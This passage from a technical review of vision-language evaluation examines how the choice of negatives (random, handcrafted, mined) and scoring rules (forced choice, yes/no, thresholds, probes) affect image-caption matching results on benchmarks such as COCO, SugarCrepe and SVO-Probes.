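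None of these formulas covers mined negatives, because a mined caption is not a random draw. Meivar and Avidan therefore warn that a set of deliberately hard distractors doesn't give the size-independent difficulty their method needs. Beating one mined caption may be as hard as beating hundreds of random ones, or barely harder than beating a few, depending on how closely the miner's similarity measure matches the tested model's mistakes.

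### Forced choice and the yes/no decision

When each photograph comes with one true and one false caption, guessing gives 50% in both formats. The yes/no format has two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure hides. The true-positive rate is the share of true captions that a model accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of false captions that it rejects. With equal numbers of both, accuracy is the average of the two rates:

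accuracy = (true-positive rate + true-negative rate) / 2.

A model that always answers "no" gets 0% of the positives and 100% of the negatives right, so it scores 50%, the same as a model that flips a coin. The matching head of FLAVA, a vision-language model from Meta, behaves almost this way and rejects practically every COCO pair.

To see how the formats relate, look at both captions of a photograph together.

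| Answer to the true caption | Answer to the false caption | Yes/no items right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 2 of 2 |
| yes | yes | 1 of 2 |
| no | no | 1 of 2 |
| no | yes | 0 of 2 |

Let s be the share of photographs in the top row and r the share in the bottom row. Each of the other photographs contributes one right answer, so accuracy is ½ + (s − r)/2. If the same model picks the right caption in forced choice for a share p of the photographs, those photographs include all of the top row and none of the bottom row, so s is at most p and r is at most 1 − p. Yes/no accuracy can therefore be anywhere from p/2 to (1 + p)/2. A model with a perfect forced-choice score may get only 50% of the yes/no decisions right.

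Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built the *VELOCITI* benchmark around this gap. They pair ten-second film clips with a true and a false caption, and ask a model about each caption separately. The model's entailment score is its probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". The usual rule counts an item as correct if the true caption scores higher. Their strict rule requires a score above 0.5 for the true caption and below 0.5 for the false one, so it measures s.

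In their example, a model shown a red traffic light gives "The traffic light is red" a score of 0.7 and "The traffic light is green" a score of 0.6. This result passes the usual rule but fails the strict one.

Under the strict rule, a system that answers "yes" at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is 25% when q is one half and 0 when the system always gives the same answer. Balanced accuracy gives every such system 50%, so unlike the strict rule, it doesn't penalize a system for favoring one answer.

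The choice of rule changed the results a great deal. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, got 83.6% by ranking and 43.1% by the strict rule, averaged over seven tests of who does what in a clip. People got 93.0% by the strict rule. The gap was larger in the control test, where the false caption comes from a random other clip and should be easy to reject. PLLaVA, an older model, ranked 90.7% of those items correctly but passed only 1.3% under the strict rule, because it said "Yes" to nearly everything. Saravanan and colleagues also split the strict score into its parts. Qwen2-VL-7B accepted 93.9% of the true captions but rejected the false partner of only 17.1% of those. GPT-4o accepted 64.5% of the true captions and rejected the false partner of 72.3% of those. These models all came out in 2024, and newer ones presumably score higher, but ranking can still hide a bias toward "yes".

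Showing a model both captions at once is not a substitute for having it judge each one separately. In one test, the true and false captions appeared as options A and B, and the model had to choose the true one in both orders. Chance was 25%, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 76.0%. Its smaller version picked the true caption 96.5% of the time when it was option B but 28.7% of the time when it was option A.

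### Why one cosine threshold does not fit every pair

A model that answers in words has a natural cut-off at 0.5, but a dual encoder only produces a cosine, so the tester has to choose the threshold. In an invented example, the cake photograph again scores 0.31 with its true caption and 0.29 with a false one, while a photograph of a dim street scores 0.24 and 0.19. The dual encoder gets both forced choices right. But the cake photograph needs a threshold between 0.29 and 0.31, and the street photograph needs one between 0.19 and 0.24. No single threshold gets more than three of the four yes-or-no decisions right, and a threshold of 0.25 gets only two.

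Cosines for true pairs are low. *Modest-Align* (2025) compares four collections of image-text pairs, and COCO's pairs had the highest average score under CLIP. They averaged 30.48 on CLIP's usual scale, a cosine of about 0.30. Two vectors with the same meaning would ideally have a cosine near 1.

The main reason is the modality gap, the separation of image and text vectors into different regions of their shared space. Liang and colleagues described it in 2022 and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) uses the same definition. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) describes CLIP's image vectors as much closer to each other than to any text. The gap can spoil searches of mixed collections, as in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025), where irrelevant text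 documents could outrank relevant screenshots just because the query was also text.

The averages explain why a threshold fails. Write an image vector as v = m + a, where m is the average image vector and a is what distinguishes this image, and write a text vector as t = n + b in the same way. The score is then

v·t = m·n + a·n + m·b + a·b.

The term m·n is the same for every pair, a·n depends only on the image, and m·b depends only on the caption. Only a·b depends on both the image and the caption. If the averages differ, at least one of them isn't zero, so the score generally contains an offset unrelated to whether the caption is true. The terms m·n and a·n cancel in a forced choice between two captions for one image, but not in a yes/no decision.

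CLIP's training does little to fix the level of the scores. Its loss computes the probability of the right caption within a batch as

exp(s₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where s₁ is the cosine with the right caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ, the temperature, ends up near 0.01. Adding the same constant to every cosine leaves this ratio unchanged. The loss therefore depends on the differences between scores and doesn't define a value at which a caption counts as true.

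Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, argue that this kind of loss also creates the gap. Liang and colleagues had suggested that the gap exists when training begins and the loss only preserves it. To rule out an initial gap, Mager and colleagues trained two image encoders with identical starting weights on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of vectors overlapped at the start but separated almost immediately.

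Fitting the threshold to labelled data helps, but each model needs its own threshold. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) used 300,000 web images and an object detector's labels to fit the cosine at which an object is as likely to be present as absent. It was 0.215 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.147 for a version trained on the open LAION-2B dataset. Text encoders also differ. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of sentence pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Rescaling each encoder's scores made them comparable. But a rescaling that preserves the order of all pairs can't correct the error with the cake and street photographs, where a false pair (0.29) scores higher than a true one (0.24).

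That takes a correction for each image or caption. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) does this for single words. It subtracts half of a word's average similarity to its 1,000 best matches, compares the result with the best score among a set of reference words, and then applies one threshold. A caption test could use a similar correction if the tester fits it on separate data.

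*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that narrowing the gap between image and text vectors after training, by shifting one set toward the other or deleting the few dimensions that drive the gap, may make a model worse at its tasks. Mager and colleagues narrowed the gap by changing the loss instead, and search performance on COCO stayed about the same. The width of the gap is therefore poor evidence of whether a model can match captions to images.

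### Scores that add instead of compare

The offsets a·n and m·b raise the more general question of how well a system could do with offsets alone. Such a system computes f(image) + g(caption), with no term that depends on both. It might learn that cluttered photographs and bland captions tend to go with "no", but it can't compare a caption with a photograph.

In this example, one photograph shows a woman cutting a cake, another shows a woman serving it, and each photograph's caption is the wrong caption for the other. The scores below use invented values for f and g.

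| | "cutting" caption, g = 1 | "serving" caption, g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| cutting photograph, f = 1 | 2 (true) | 1 (false) |
| serving photograph, f = 0 | 1 (false) | 0 (true) |

There are four forced choices, one for each photograph and one for each caption. When the system chooses a caption for a photograph, f is the same for both options, so it picks the caption with the higher g for both photographs and is right once and wrong once. For the same reason, it picks the photograph with the higher f for both captions. Whatever f and g are, the system gets exactly two of the four choices right, unless there are ties.

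An additive system can do slightly better on the yes/no decisions, but it can't get all four right. To do so, it would have to score both true pairs above the threshold θ and both false pairs at or below it. The scores of the true pairs would then add up to more than 2θ and those of the false pairs to at most 2θ, but both sums equal f₁ + f₂ + g₁ + g₂. It can get three right: in the table, a threshold of 1.5 misjudges only the serving photograph with its own caption. An additive system can therefore reach 75% on fully crossed pairs without comparing images with captions.

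This guarantee holds only with the full crossing. Suppose the wrong captions form a longer loop, so that photograph 1 gets caption 2, photograph 2 gets caption 3, and so on until the last photograph gets caption 1. If g falls steadily from caption 1 to the last, an additive system picks the right caption for every photograph except the last, so it can score 99% on a loop of 100 photographs. Assigning mined captions one-to-one produces loops of all lengths, and a system can exploit this on new captions if the miner usually picks a slightly blander caption than the true one.

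Benchmarks with crossed pairs usually give credit only for a whole group. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions with the same words in different arrangements. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) gives three scores. The text score requires the right caption for both images, the image score requires the right image for both captions, and the group score requires all four choices to be right. The paper puts chance for the group score at about 6% (¼ × ¼), but the choices aren't independent because they share scores. With four random scores, the two true pairs score highest one time in six, so chance is about 17%. The 6% figure would be correct for independent guesses on four yes/no questions. *NaturalBench* (2024) uses that format, with two images and two questions whose answers differ between the images, and a language model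 that couldn't see the images did no better than chance on it. An additive system always gets zero on the text, image and group scores.

Offsets can also hide a model's ability to compare. Suppose a model picks the right caption for both images but fails the image choices because one image scores higher with both captions. Subtracting each image's average score over the two captions corrects the image choices without changing the caption choices. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) reports this pattern for CLIP on Winoground. A correction called mean-erasure raised the group score from 9.0% to 31.0%, while the text score stayed at 31.0%. The remaining 69% of items failed because the model preferred a wrong caption, which no offset correction of this kind can fix.

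The argument applies directly to trained probes. The simplest probe joins the image vector and the caption vector end to end and fits one weight to each number. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, point out that such a model is additive, since

w·[v; t] + b = (w_v·v + b) + w_t·t.

Passing the result through a logistic function doesn't help, because it only moves the threshold. They confirmed this on artificial data where the label was "yes" if two random vectors had a positive inner product. The linear model scored 52.8%, a polynomial one 99.6% and a small neural network 99.0%.

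Several kinds of feature let a probe compare the two inputs:

- the products v₁t₁, v₂t₂ and so on, if the two vectors share a space, as CLIP's do;
- a bilinear form vᵀMt, in which M holds a weight for every combination of an image number and a text number, so that the two spaces needn't match;
- a neural network with a hidden layer on the joined vectors;
- the internal states of a model that has already read both the image and the caption. A linear probe is fine here, because the comparison can take place before the probe sees anything.

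Hessel and Lee also give a way to measure how much of an existing score comes from offsets. The tester runs the model on every image with every caption, then replaces each pair's score with the caption's average plus the image's average minus the overall average. This is the closest additive approximation to the model. In the artificial task, it brought the polynomial model down to 49.4%. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images that was balanced to require both inputs, it cut the accuracy of a model called LXMERT from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%, so much of LXMERT's accuracy came from cues that didn't involve comparing the question with the image.

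### Random labels as a control for trained probes

A probe that can compare the inputs can also learn more of the task itself. A bilinear form on two 512-dimensional vectors has 262,144 weights. Trained on 10,000 pairs, it can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so a good fit is weak evidence about the vectors.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a measure to address this worry in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from a language model's vectors. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

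| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look the same on the real task. But the large network learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably help.

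This design can't be copied directly for captions because captions, unlike words, don't recur between training and test data when the data is split by image. If each caption got a random label, every probe would score about 50% on new captions, and the control would be useless. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with probes of a language model's states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe can learn only how often each position leads to success. For image-text entailment, objects do recur, so a tester could group pairs by which objects appear in both the image and the caption, then shuffle labels within each group. The control probe could then learn only how often the pairs in each group are true, and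 the real probe's lead over it would measure what the real probe reads beyond objects.

Researchers disagree about how much selectivity proves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike any natural language task because their best possible solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, and a rich representation may make random labels easier to learn. Selectivity is thus more useful for comparing probes on the same vectors than for ranking models. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

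Controls help interpret only high scores. In *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues (2021) designed probing tasks for pairs of COCO images and captions. They warn that low scores are harder to interpret because the classifier may have been unsuitable. The clearest example is a linear probe on joined vectors, which gets half of the forced choices right on fully crossed pairs, whatever the vectors contain.

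## Experiments that change only the negatives

Two tests with different negatives usually differ in other ways too, such as their photographs, the number of options or the rule that turns scores into decisions. Any of these differences could explain why a model does worse on one of them. To isolate the effect of the negatives, an experimenter has to keep the model, the query, the true answer and the scoring rule the same and change only the wrong answers. Beňová and colleagues did this in October 2026 with six models and two benchmarks, one of which uses COCO photographs.

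One of their queries is the caption "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle." All six models score the correct photograph above the benchmark's own negative, which differs in the object. But five of the six score a third photograph even higher. That photograph came from a search, and the annotators judged it wrong for the caption. A test with only the benchmark's negative would have counted all six models as correct on this caption.

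### Four sources of wrong answers

SVO-Probes has 33,685 items, each with a caption, a photograph that fits it, and a photograph showing a different subject, verb or object. SugarCrepe has 7,511 items, each with a COCO photograph, one of its own captions, and an edited caption with the wrong object, attribute or relation. Beňová and colleagues treated both benchmarks as search tasks. The models searched the benchmark's own captions and photographs for SVO-Probes, and all of COCO's 2017 validation set for SugarCrepe.

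The team drew 100 random caption-photograph pairs from each benchmark. They used each caption to search for photographs and each photograph to search for captions, and every model returned its ten highest-scoring results per query. Four models ran as dual encoders without further training: CLIP, FLAVA, Google's SigLIP2 and a reduced version of BLIP-2 that uses one of its 32 image vectors and skips the matching head. The other two were Qwen2.5-VL with the COCO-trained adapter and Qwen3-VL-Embed, a two-billion-parameter model built for embedding.

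Judges then marked each result as right or wrong for its query. On SVO-Probes, three annotators judged the captions that the four dual encoders had retrieved, and the majority decided. One of the three, an author of the paper, judged the other SVO-Probes lists alone. On COCO, OpenAI's o3 model did the judging, and the same author checked a sample of 709 pairs. The merged SVO-Probes lists held 3,714 distinct pairs in each direction. The merged COCO lists held 3,071 for caption queries and 3,491 for photograph queries.

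This gave the researchers four sources of negatives for the same query:

- the benchmark's handcrafted negatives;
- ten random items, averaged over 20 draws that all the models shared;
- wrong items that other models had retrieved and the tested model had not;
- wrong items that the tested model had retrieved itself.

The last two are mined negatives, chosen by the models' image-caption scores instead of by caption similarity. The measure is the share of negatives that score below the highest-scoring correct answer. Each COCO photograph has five captions, so only one of them has to score higher than the negative.

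### What random and retrieved captions cost

The table gives this share, in percent, for photograph queries and three of the six models. The last column pools every wrong caption that any of the six models retrieved.

| Benchmark | Model | Random | Handcrafted | Retrieved by other models | Retrieved by the same model | All retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO with SugarCrepe | CLIP | 100.0 | 93.8 | 97.4 | 73.7 | 90.3 |
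| COCO with SugarCrepe | SigLIP2 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 95.5 |
| COCO with SugarCrepe | Qwen3-VL-Embed | 100.0 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 88.4 | 98.1 |
| SVO-Probes | CLIP | 98.7 | 87.8 | 76.8 | 19.4 | 61.5 |
| SVO-Probes | SigLIP2 | 99.6 | 94.6 | 87.8 | 46.0 | 81.0 |
| SVO-Probes | Qwen3-VL-Embed | 99.7 | 95.7 | 88.0 | 37.3 | 81.4 |

All six models score the correct caption above a random COCO caption 99.9 to 100% of the time. A test with random negatives can therefore only detect broken models, and can't distinguish CLIP (2021) from an embedding model released in 2026.

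Captions retrieved by other models look almost as easy on COCO, with scores of 97.4 to 99.8%, but this is largely because the researchers left out every caption in the tested model's own top ten. For 78 to 95% of the COCO photographs, depending on the model, that top ten included one of the photograph's own captions, so the model had already ranked a correct caption above all of these negatives. It could only make errors on the remaining 5 to 22%. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that mined captions are easy.

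The model's own retrievals have the opposite bias, and the six models score only 64 to 88% against them on COCO. The pooled column is probably the best one for comparing models, since it tests all six on the same captions and includes the top ten from each. In that column, CLIP scores 90.3% and Qwen3-VL-Embed 98.1%, while both score 100% against random captions.

A search has to rank the right caption above all the wrong ones, so the researchers also counted how often the right answer beat every negative in a set. They measured this directly for random sets of up to the whole dataset instead of extrapolating from the two-way score with p^k. On COCO, ten captions retrieved by other models lowered accuracy as much as 150 to 740 random ones, depending on the model. For caption queries, ten retrieved photographs lowered accuracy as much as 130 to 230 random ones. One retrieved caption thus had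 very roughly the effect of 15 to 74 random ones, even under a rule that excluded the tested model's own worst errors.

Some of that difficulty may come from bad labels. In a check of o3's COCO judgments, o3 had rejected about a third of the pairs that the expert accepted. With the overall agreement of 88.8%, this implies that the expert would have accepted about one in ten of the pairs that o3 rejected. On the 24 queries that the expert labelled, switching to the expert's labels changed the scores on a model's own retrievals by 2.1 points on average and by 7 at most. The researchers consider this sample too small to rule out a larger effect across the whole pool.

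### Handcrafted negatives are easier on one benchmark and harder on the other

On SVO-Probes, the handcrafted negatives were 4 to 13 points harder than random items, and the negatives retrieved by other models were 6 to 11 points harder than the handcrafted ones. The second difference was statistically significant for every model in both directions. It was larger on the queries where the exclusion rule left something to test, which were those with the right answer outside the model's top ten (40 to 72 of the 100 queries, depending on the model and the direction). On these queries, the right answer scored above the handcrafted negatives 79 to 91% of the time and above the retrieved ones 63 to 74% of the time.

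Beňová and colleagues tested whether this gap would disappear with different selections of negatives. When they kept only the wrong captions that all three annotators had rejected, the handcrafted negatives were still 4 to 8 points easier, although for two of the models the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level. The gap was 6 to 9 points when they kept only the items that o3 had also rejected, and 6 to 12 points when they removed the items that only the two Qwen models had retrieved, which had a single annotator. It grew to 11 to 19 points when they took only each model's top three results instead of its top ten. This fits the idea that the highest-ranked wrong answers are the hardest, and suggests that a deeper pool would shrink the gap.

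The fourth check concerned scoring. On SVO-Probes, they had scored CLIP, FLAVA and SigLIP2 with dot products of unnormalized vectors. Switching to cosine similarity improved these models' search results but left a gap of 6 to 11 points on the same negatives.

SugarCrepe gave the opposite result. All six models were less accurate on its edited captions than on captions retrieved by other models, and the difference was clear for four of them. The difference is larger if the model has to score the edited caption below the specific caption it was edited from, instead of below any of the photograph's five. Accuracy on the edited captions then falls to 69 to 80%, 8 to 16 points below accuracy on the retrieved captions.

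Beňová and colleagues say that they can't attribute the reversal to a single cause, so it doesn't show that SugarCrepe is the better-made benchmark. SugarCrepe's builders threw out edits that a text-only model could reject, but that rule also made the retrieved COCO captions look easy. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too. SugarCrepe's negatives are captions while those of SVO-Probes are photographs, SugarCrepe's photographs have five right answers instead of usually one, and o3 did the judging instead of people. Knowing that negatives are "handcrafted" doesn't tell a builder how hard they are, so the builder has to measure their difficulty.

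Within one row of the table, only the source of the negatives changes, so differences across the row are effects of that source. But changing the source also changes several properties of the negatives, including how similar they are to the right answer, how natural they sound and how likely they are to be mislabelled. The experiment can't show which of these properties caused a model's mistakes, or whether the model's vectors lacked the necessary information or contained it but were compared badly.

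The annotators recorded what was wrong with each rejected item. The most common error in every model's lists was a wrong verb (39 to 53%), followed for most models by a wrong object (24 to 41%). This looks like a weakness with actions, and it agrees with the benchmark's own items, where CLIP got 79.9% right when the verb differed and 87.0% when the object did. However, a collection of everyday photographs may contain many pictures of the same people and things doing something else, in which case a model that searched by objects alone would also return mostly verb errors.

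### Yes/no decisions on the retrieved pairs

All of these results come from comparing scores. Beňová and colleagues had a verdict for each retrieved pair, so they could also test yes/no decisions on hard true and false pairs that a search had returned. They tested four systems: the matching heads of BLIP-2 and FLAVA, the original Qwen2.5-VL model prompted to answer yes or no, and a yes/no procedure built on Qwen3-VL-Embed. The table shows the results for photograph queries, in percent.

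| System | SVO-Probes: true pairs accepted | SVO-Probes: false pairs rejected | COCO: true pairs accepted | COCO: false pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 matching head | 13 | 94 | 75 | 79 |
| FLAVA matching head | 46 | 62 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, prompted | 74 | 84 | 84 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed, yes/no | 92 | 50 | 94 | 55 |

Both matching heads lean towards "no match", though not on every test. BLIP-2's head rejected 87% of the true captions on SVO-Probes but showed almost no bias on COCO's captions. For COCO caption queries it leaned towards "no" again, accepting 60% of the true pairs and rejecting 91% of the false ones. FLAVA's head always answered "no" on COCO but leaned only mildly that way on SVO-Probes, where it did little better than chance.

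The FLAVA result matters for COCO tests because how well the model's embeddings ranked captions did not indicate whether its matching head could accept or reject a single pair. The embeddings ranked the COCO captions above every random caption and above 99.7% of the captions that other models retrieved.

Plain accuracy would also have hidden the problem. Among the pairs for COCO caption queries, o3 had judged 83% to be wrong, so FLAVA's constant "no" scored 83%. BLIP-2's head, which can tell true pairs from false ones to some extent, scored 86%. A balanced test can hide the difference between the two heads. On SVO-Probes' own pairs, half matches and half mismatches, they scored 63.4% and 62.4%, but on the retrieved pairs FLAVA's head rejected nearly everything, while BLIP-2's often made both kinds of error.

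Only the prompted Qwen2.5-VL wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected captions at similar rates on both benchmarks. Its accuracy also shows the same reversal as the ranking scores. On SVO-Probes it got 86.8% of the benchmark's own pairs right and 79% of the retrieved pairs, while on COCO photographs it got 84.8% of SugarCrepe's pairs right and 85% of the retrieved ones. The Qwen3-VL-Embed procedure leaned toward accepting captions, and accepted about half of the false ones. Beňová and colleagues present these results as observations about four systems, and a different prompt or threshold might well change them.

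### Does passing the test predict a successful search?

Benchmarks with handcrafted negatives are supposed to predict how a model behaves in real use. Beňová and colleagues tested this query by query on SVO-Probes. A model passed a query if it scored the right answer above all of that query's handcrafted negatives, which happened for 65 to 86% of queries. They then checked whether the model's first search result for the same query was correct.

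Whether a model's first result was correct hardly depended on whether the model had passed the query. Across the six models and both directions, the first result was correct for 52 to 91% of the queries that a model passed and 53 to 86% of those it failed. No model showed a significant association. But each model failed only 14 to 35 queries, and the researchers note that their test would miss moderate effects. For example, if a model passed 80 queries and failed 20, and its first result was correct for 75% of the passed queries and 60% of the failed ones, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points, so a real gap of 15 points would usually go undetected. The study therefore doesn't support the prediction, but it doesn't give good reason to reject it.

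Comparing whole models is just as inconclusive, because there are only six. FLAVA and SigLIP2, though, scored nearly the same on SVO-Probes' own items (86.3% and 86.0%) but differed when the query was a photograph: SigLIP2's first caption was right for 78 of 100 queries, and FLAVA's for 62.

These success rates depend on the human judgments. The first result was right for only 6 to 21% of the queries by SVO-Probes' own labels, but for 54 to 90% by the human labels. Most of the apparent failures were items that fit the query but belonged to another item of the benchmark. On COCO the same correction, with o3 as judge, raised success from 22–69% to 40–93%. The whole top ten is a bigger concern for anyone building yes/no tests. On SVO-Probes, 47 to 70% of the items in the models' top-ten lists were correct. Most queries have a single official answer, so without the judging nearly all the other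 correct items would have become mislabelled negatives.

That makes it worth knowing whether a model can do the judging. Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.64 to 0.68 between the three annotators. When o3 replaced one of them, its agreement with each individual annotator was 0.57 to 0.61. Its agreement with the majority vote was 0.65, but a majority vote is less noisy than any one person, so the comparison with individuals is fairer. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached only 0.46 against the majority, mainly because it rejected captions that people accepted.

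On COCO, o3 judged 6,554 pairs for about six dollars. It agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.66 but missed more true pairs than it had on SVO-Probes. A newer model would presumably do better, but the change in o3's strictness between the two benchmarks is a good reason to check any automatic judge against people on the dataset it will be used on.

### Models that choose among several options at once

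A multimodal language model can receive all the options in one prompt, which makes it easy to test with random and mined negatives. This format also introduces a position bias that can hide the negatives' effect. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (Xian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the open model LLaVA-OneVision had to pick the one image out of eight that matched a caption. The model chose the seventh image 49% of the time and never chose the fourth, regardless of which image was correct.

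Their main experiment used four COCO images per caption. The three wrong images were either random or the nearest neighbours of the right image in CLIP's image space. They then corrected for position bias. For five calibration examples, they moved the right image through every position and recorded how the model's answers shifted. For each new item, they estimated the right image's position from the model's attention weights and removed the bias for that position. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25%.

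| Model | Random, uncorrected | Mined, uncorrected | Random, corrected | Mined, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.7 | 38.0 | 94.9 | 65.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 67.5 | 49.6 | 98.7 | 71.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 61.0 | 94.8 | 76.6 |

Mined images lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 points without the correction and by 18 to 29 points with it. Before the correction, position bias caused so many errors on the easy items that the effect of the negatives looked about half its actual size. The remaining errors may not all be failures of perception, because an image that CLIP places next to the right one may also fit the caption. Xian and colleagues varied images, not captions, so their results show the size of the effect in a related task.

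In an experiment on object labels, the source of the mined negatives mattered as much as the mining itself. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the right class name from four for each of 625 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. They drew the three wrong names either at random, from the names closest to the right one according to BERT (a text encoder), or from the classes that EVA-02, a strong image classifier, most often confuses with the right one. The photographs and models stayed the same.

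| Model | Random names | Names similar in text | Names that an image classifier confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 |

The four models are within half a point of each other on random names and almost 11 points apart on the hardest ones. Mining by text produced about half the drop that mining by visual confusion did. Kisel and colleagues explain this with the class "lens cap", whose nearest neighbours in text, "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", share a word with it but look nothing like it. Mining captions by text could have the same problem, although a whole sentence contains more information than a two-word name.

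Their data also show a problem with random options. Human annotators who relabelled the 625 photographs rejected ImageNet's original label for 55 of them. Given that label and three random names, GPT-4o picked the rejected label almost every time, because the random names were even worse. Under the usual scoring, this counted as correct. A yes/no question about the label alone would have exposed the error, at least in a model that agrees with the annotators.

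Results are similar for descriptions of image regions. The model in *FG-CLIP 2* (2025) had to pick a region's true description from eleven, ten of which had altered details. Its smallest version was right 92.0% of the time when the alterations were crude and 52.3% when they were subtle. A larger version reached only 55.5% on the subtle ones.

### Frontier models on mined candidates

Dutta and Kanungo tested stronger systems in August 2026. They matched each of 1,000 Flickr30k captions with 25 photographs, the correct one and the 24 whose captions an independent text encoder rated most similar to the query caption. Two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Amazon's Nova 2, scored each photograph separately. The other two systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, received all 25 photographs in random order in one prompt and returned a ranking.

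Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the right photograph first for 80.4% of the captions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 79.6% and GPT-4.1 for 78.9%. The differences among these three were not statistically significant. Nova 2 scored 67.3%, possibly because it was run in its general-purpose setting instead of the one for image search. Random guessing would score 4%. The embedding models were also far faster. With the vectors computed in advance, Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the candidates for all 1,000 captions in under a second, while GPT-4.1 took about 6,100 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 9,400.

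The study had no condition with random photographs, so we can't tell how much of the roughly 20% error rate came from the mining. Results on random COCO items suggest that most of it did, since even CLIP scores the correct photograph above a random one 99.7% of the time in one-to-one comparisons. The format also differed between systems, because the language models could compare photographs with each other while the embedding models could not.

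Dutta and Kanungo suspect that their miner favours embedding models, but it could just as well disadvantage them. An embedding model that arranges sentences much as the miner does would place the chosen photographs close to the query, which should make them harder for that model to reject. The scores don't resolve this, because one embedding model is level with the language models and the other is well behind them. The experiment with class names suggests that a different kind of miner could change the scores by several points.

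The pattern of errors is more informative about the labels. If the mistakes of Gemini Embedding 2 and GPT-4.1 had been independent, the two systems would have failed together on about 41 of the 1,000 captions, but they failed together on 123. The systems work in very different ways, yet they failed on many of the same captions, either because the distinctions were hard or because the caption fitted more than one photograph. Dutta and Kanungo acknowledge the second possibility and print an example in which only Gemini Embedding 2 chose the official photograph, but the photographs the other systems chose fit the caption reasonably well.

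## Human relabelling of captions marked as wrong

A mined caption that several unrelated systems match to a photograph may be a hard negative, or it may be true of the photograph. COCO's labels can't separate the two cases because they record only which photograph each caption was written for, not whether it is also true of others. Someone has to look at the photograph to find out.

### Why mining finds the true ones

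A caption drawn at random as a negative seldom fits the photograph. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, had people check candidate captions for photographs in COCO's test set and found that an average of 17.9 fit each photograph, while COCO lists 5. The test set has about 25,000 captions, so a caption drawn at random from the other photographs is one of the 13 extra ones about once in 2,000 draws. The real rate must be higher, because people checked only captions that a model had ranked near the top, but it is still small. Yan, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Revising Image-Text Retrieval via Multi-Modal Entailment*, looked for extreme cases and found a baseball photograph with 89 fitting captions, about 0.4% of the set.

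Mining puts these few captions at the top of the list because it searches for captions that resemble the photograph's own, and captions that are true of the photograph tend to do so. For one photograph of a tennis player, people accepted more than 40 captions, nearly all of them variations on a man with a racket. A miner that takes the nearest caption from another photograph will probably pick one of these. Vague captions are a risk for any photograph. Yan and colleagues found that "A picture of something and it appears like food" fits 178 photographs.

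### What people found when they looked

COCO's test set has 125 million possible image-caption pairs, too many for people to judge, so Chun and colleagues had models propose candidates and people judge them. For each of 1,261 photographs and 1,332 captions, five models of different designs each returned their top five matches. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged 43,200 of these pairs on a four-point scale from "100% YES" to "100% NO". Each batch of 20 pairs included one known match and one random mismatch as a check, and the researchers rejected 807 of the 2,969 submitted batches.

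The workers accepted 21,995 pairs. Together with matches from an earlier dataset, these raised the average number of correct captions per photograph from 5 to 17.9, and of correct photographs per caption from 1 to 8.5. About 97% of the COCO pairs that the workers checked were correct, but COCO's pairs made up only 21% of the correct captions for a photograph and 14% of the correct photographs for a caption.

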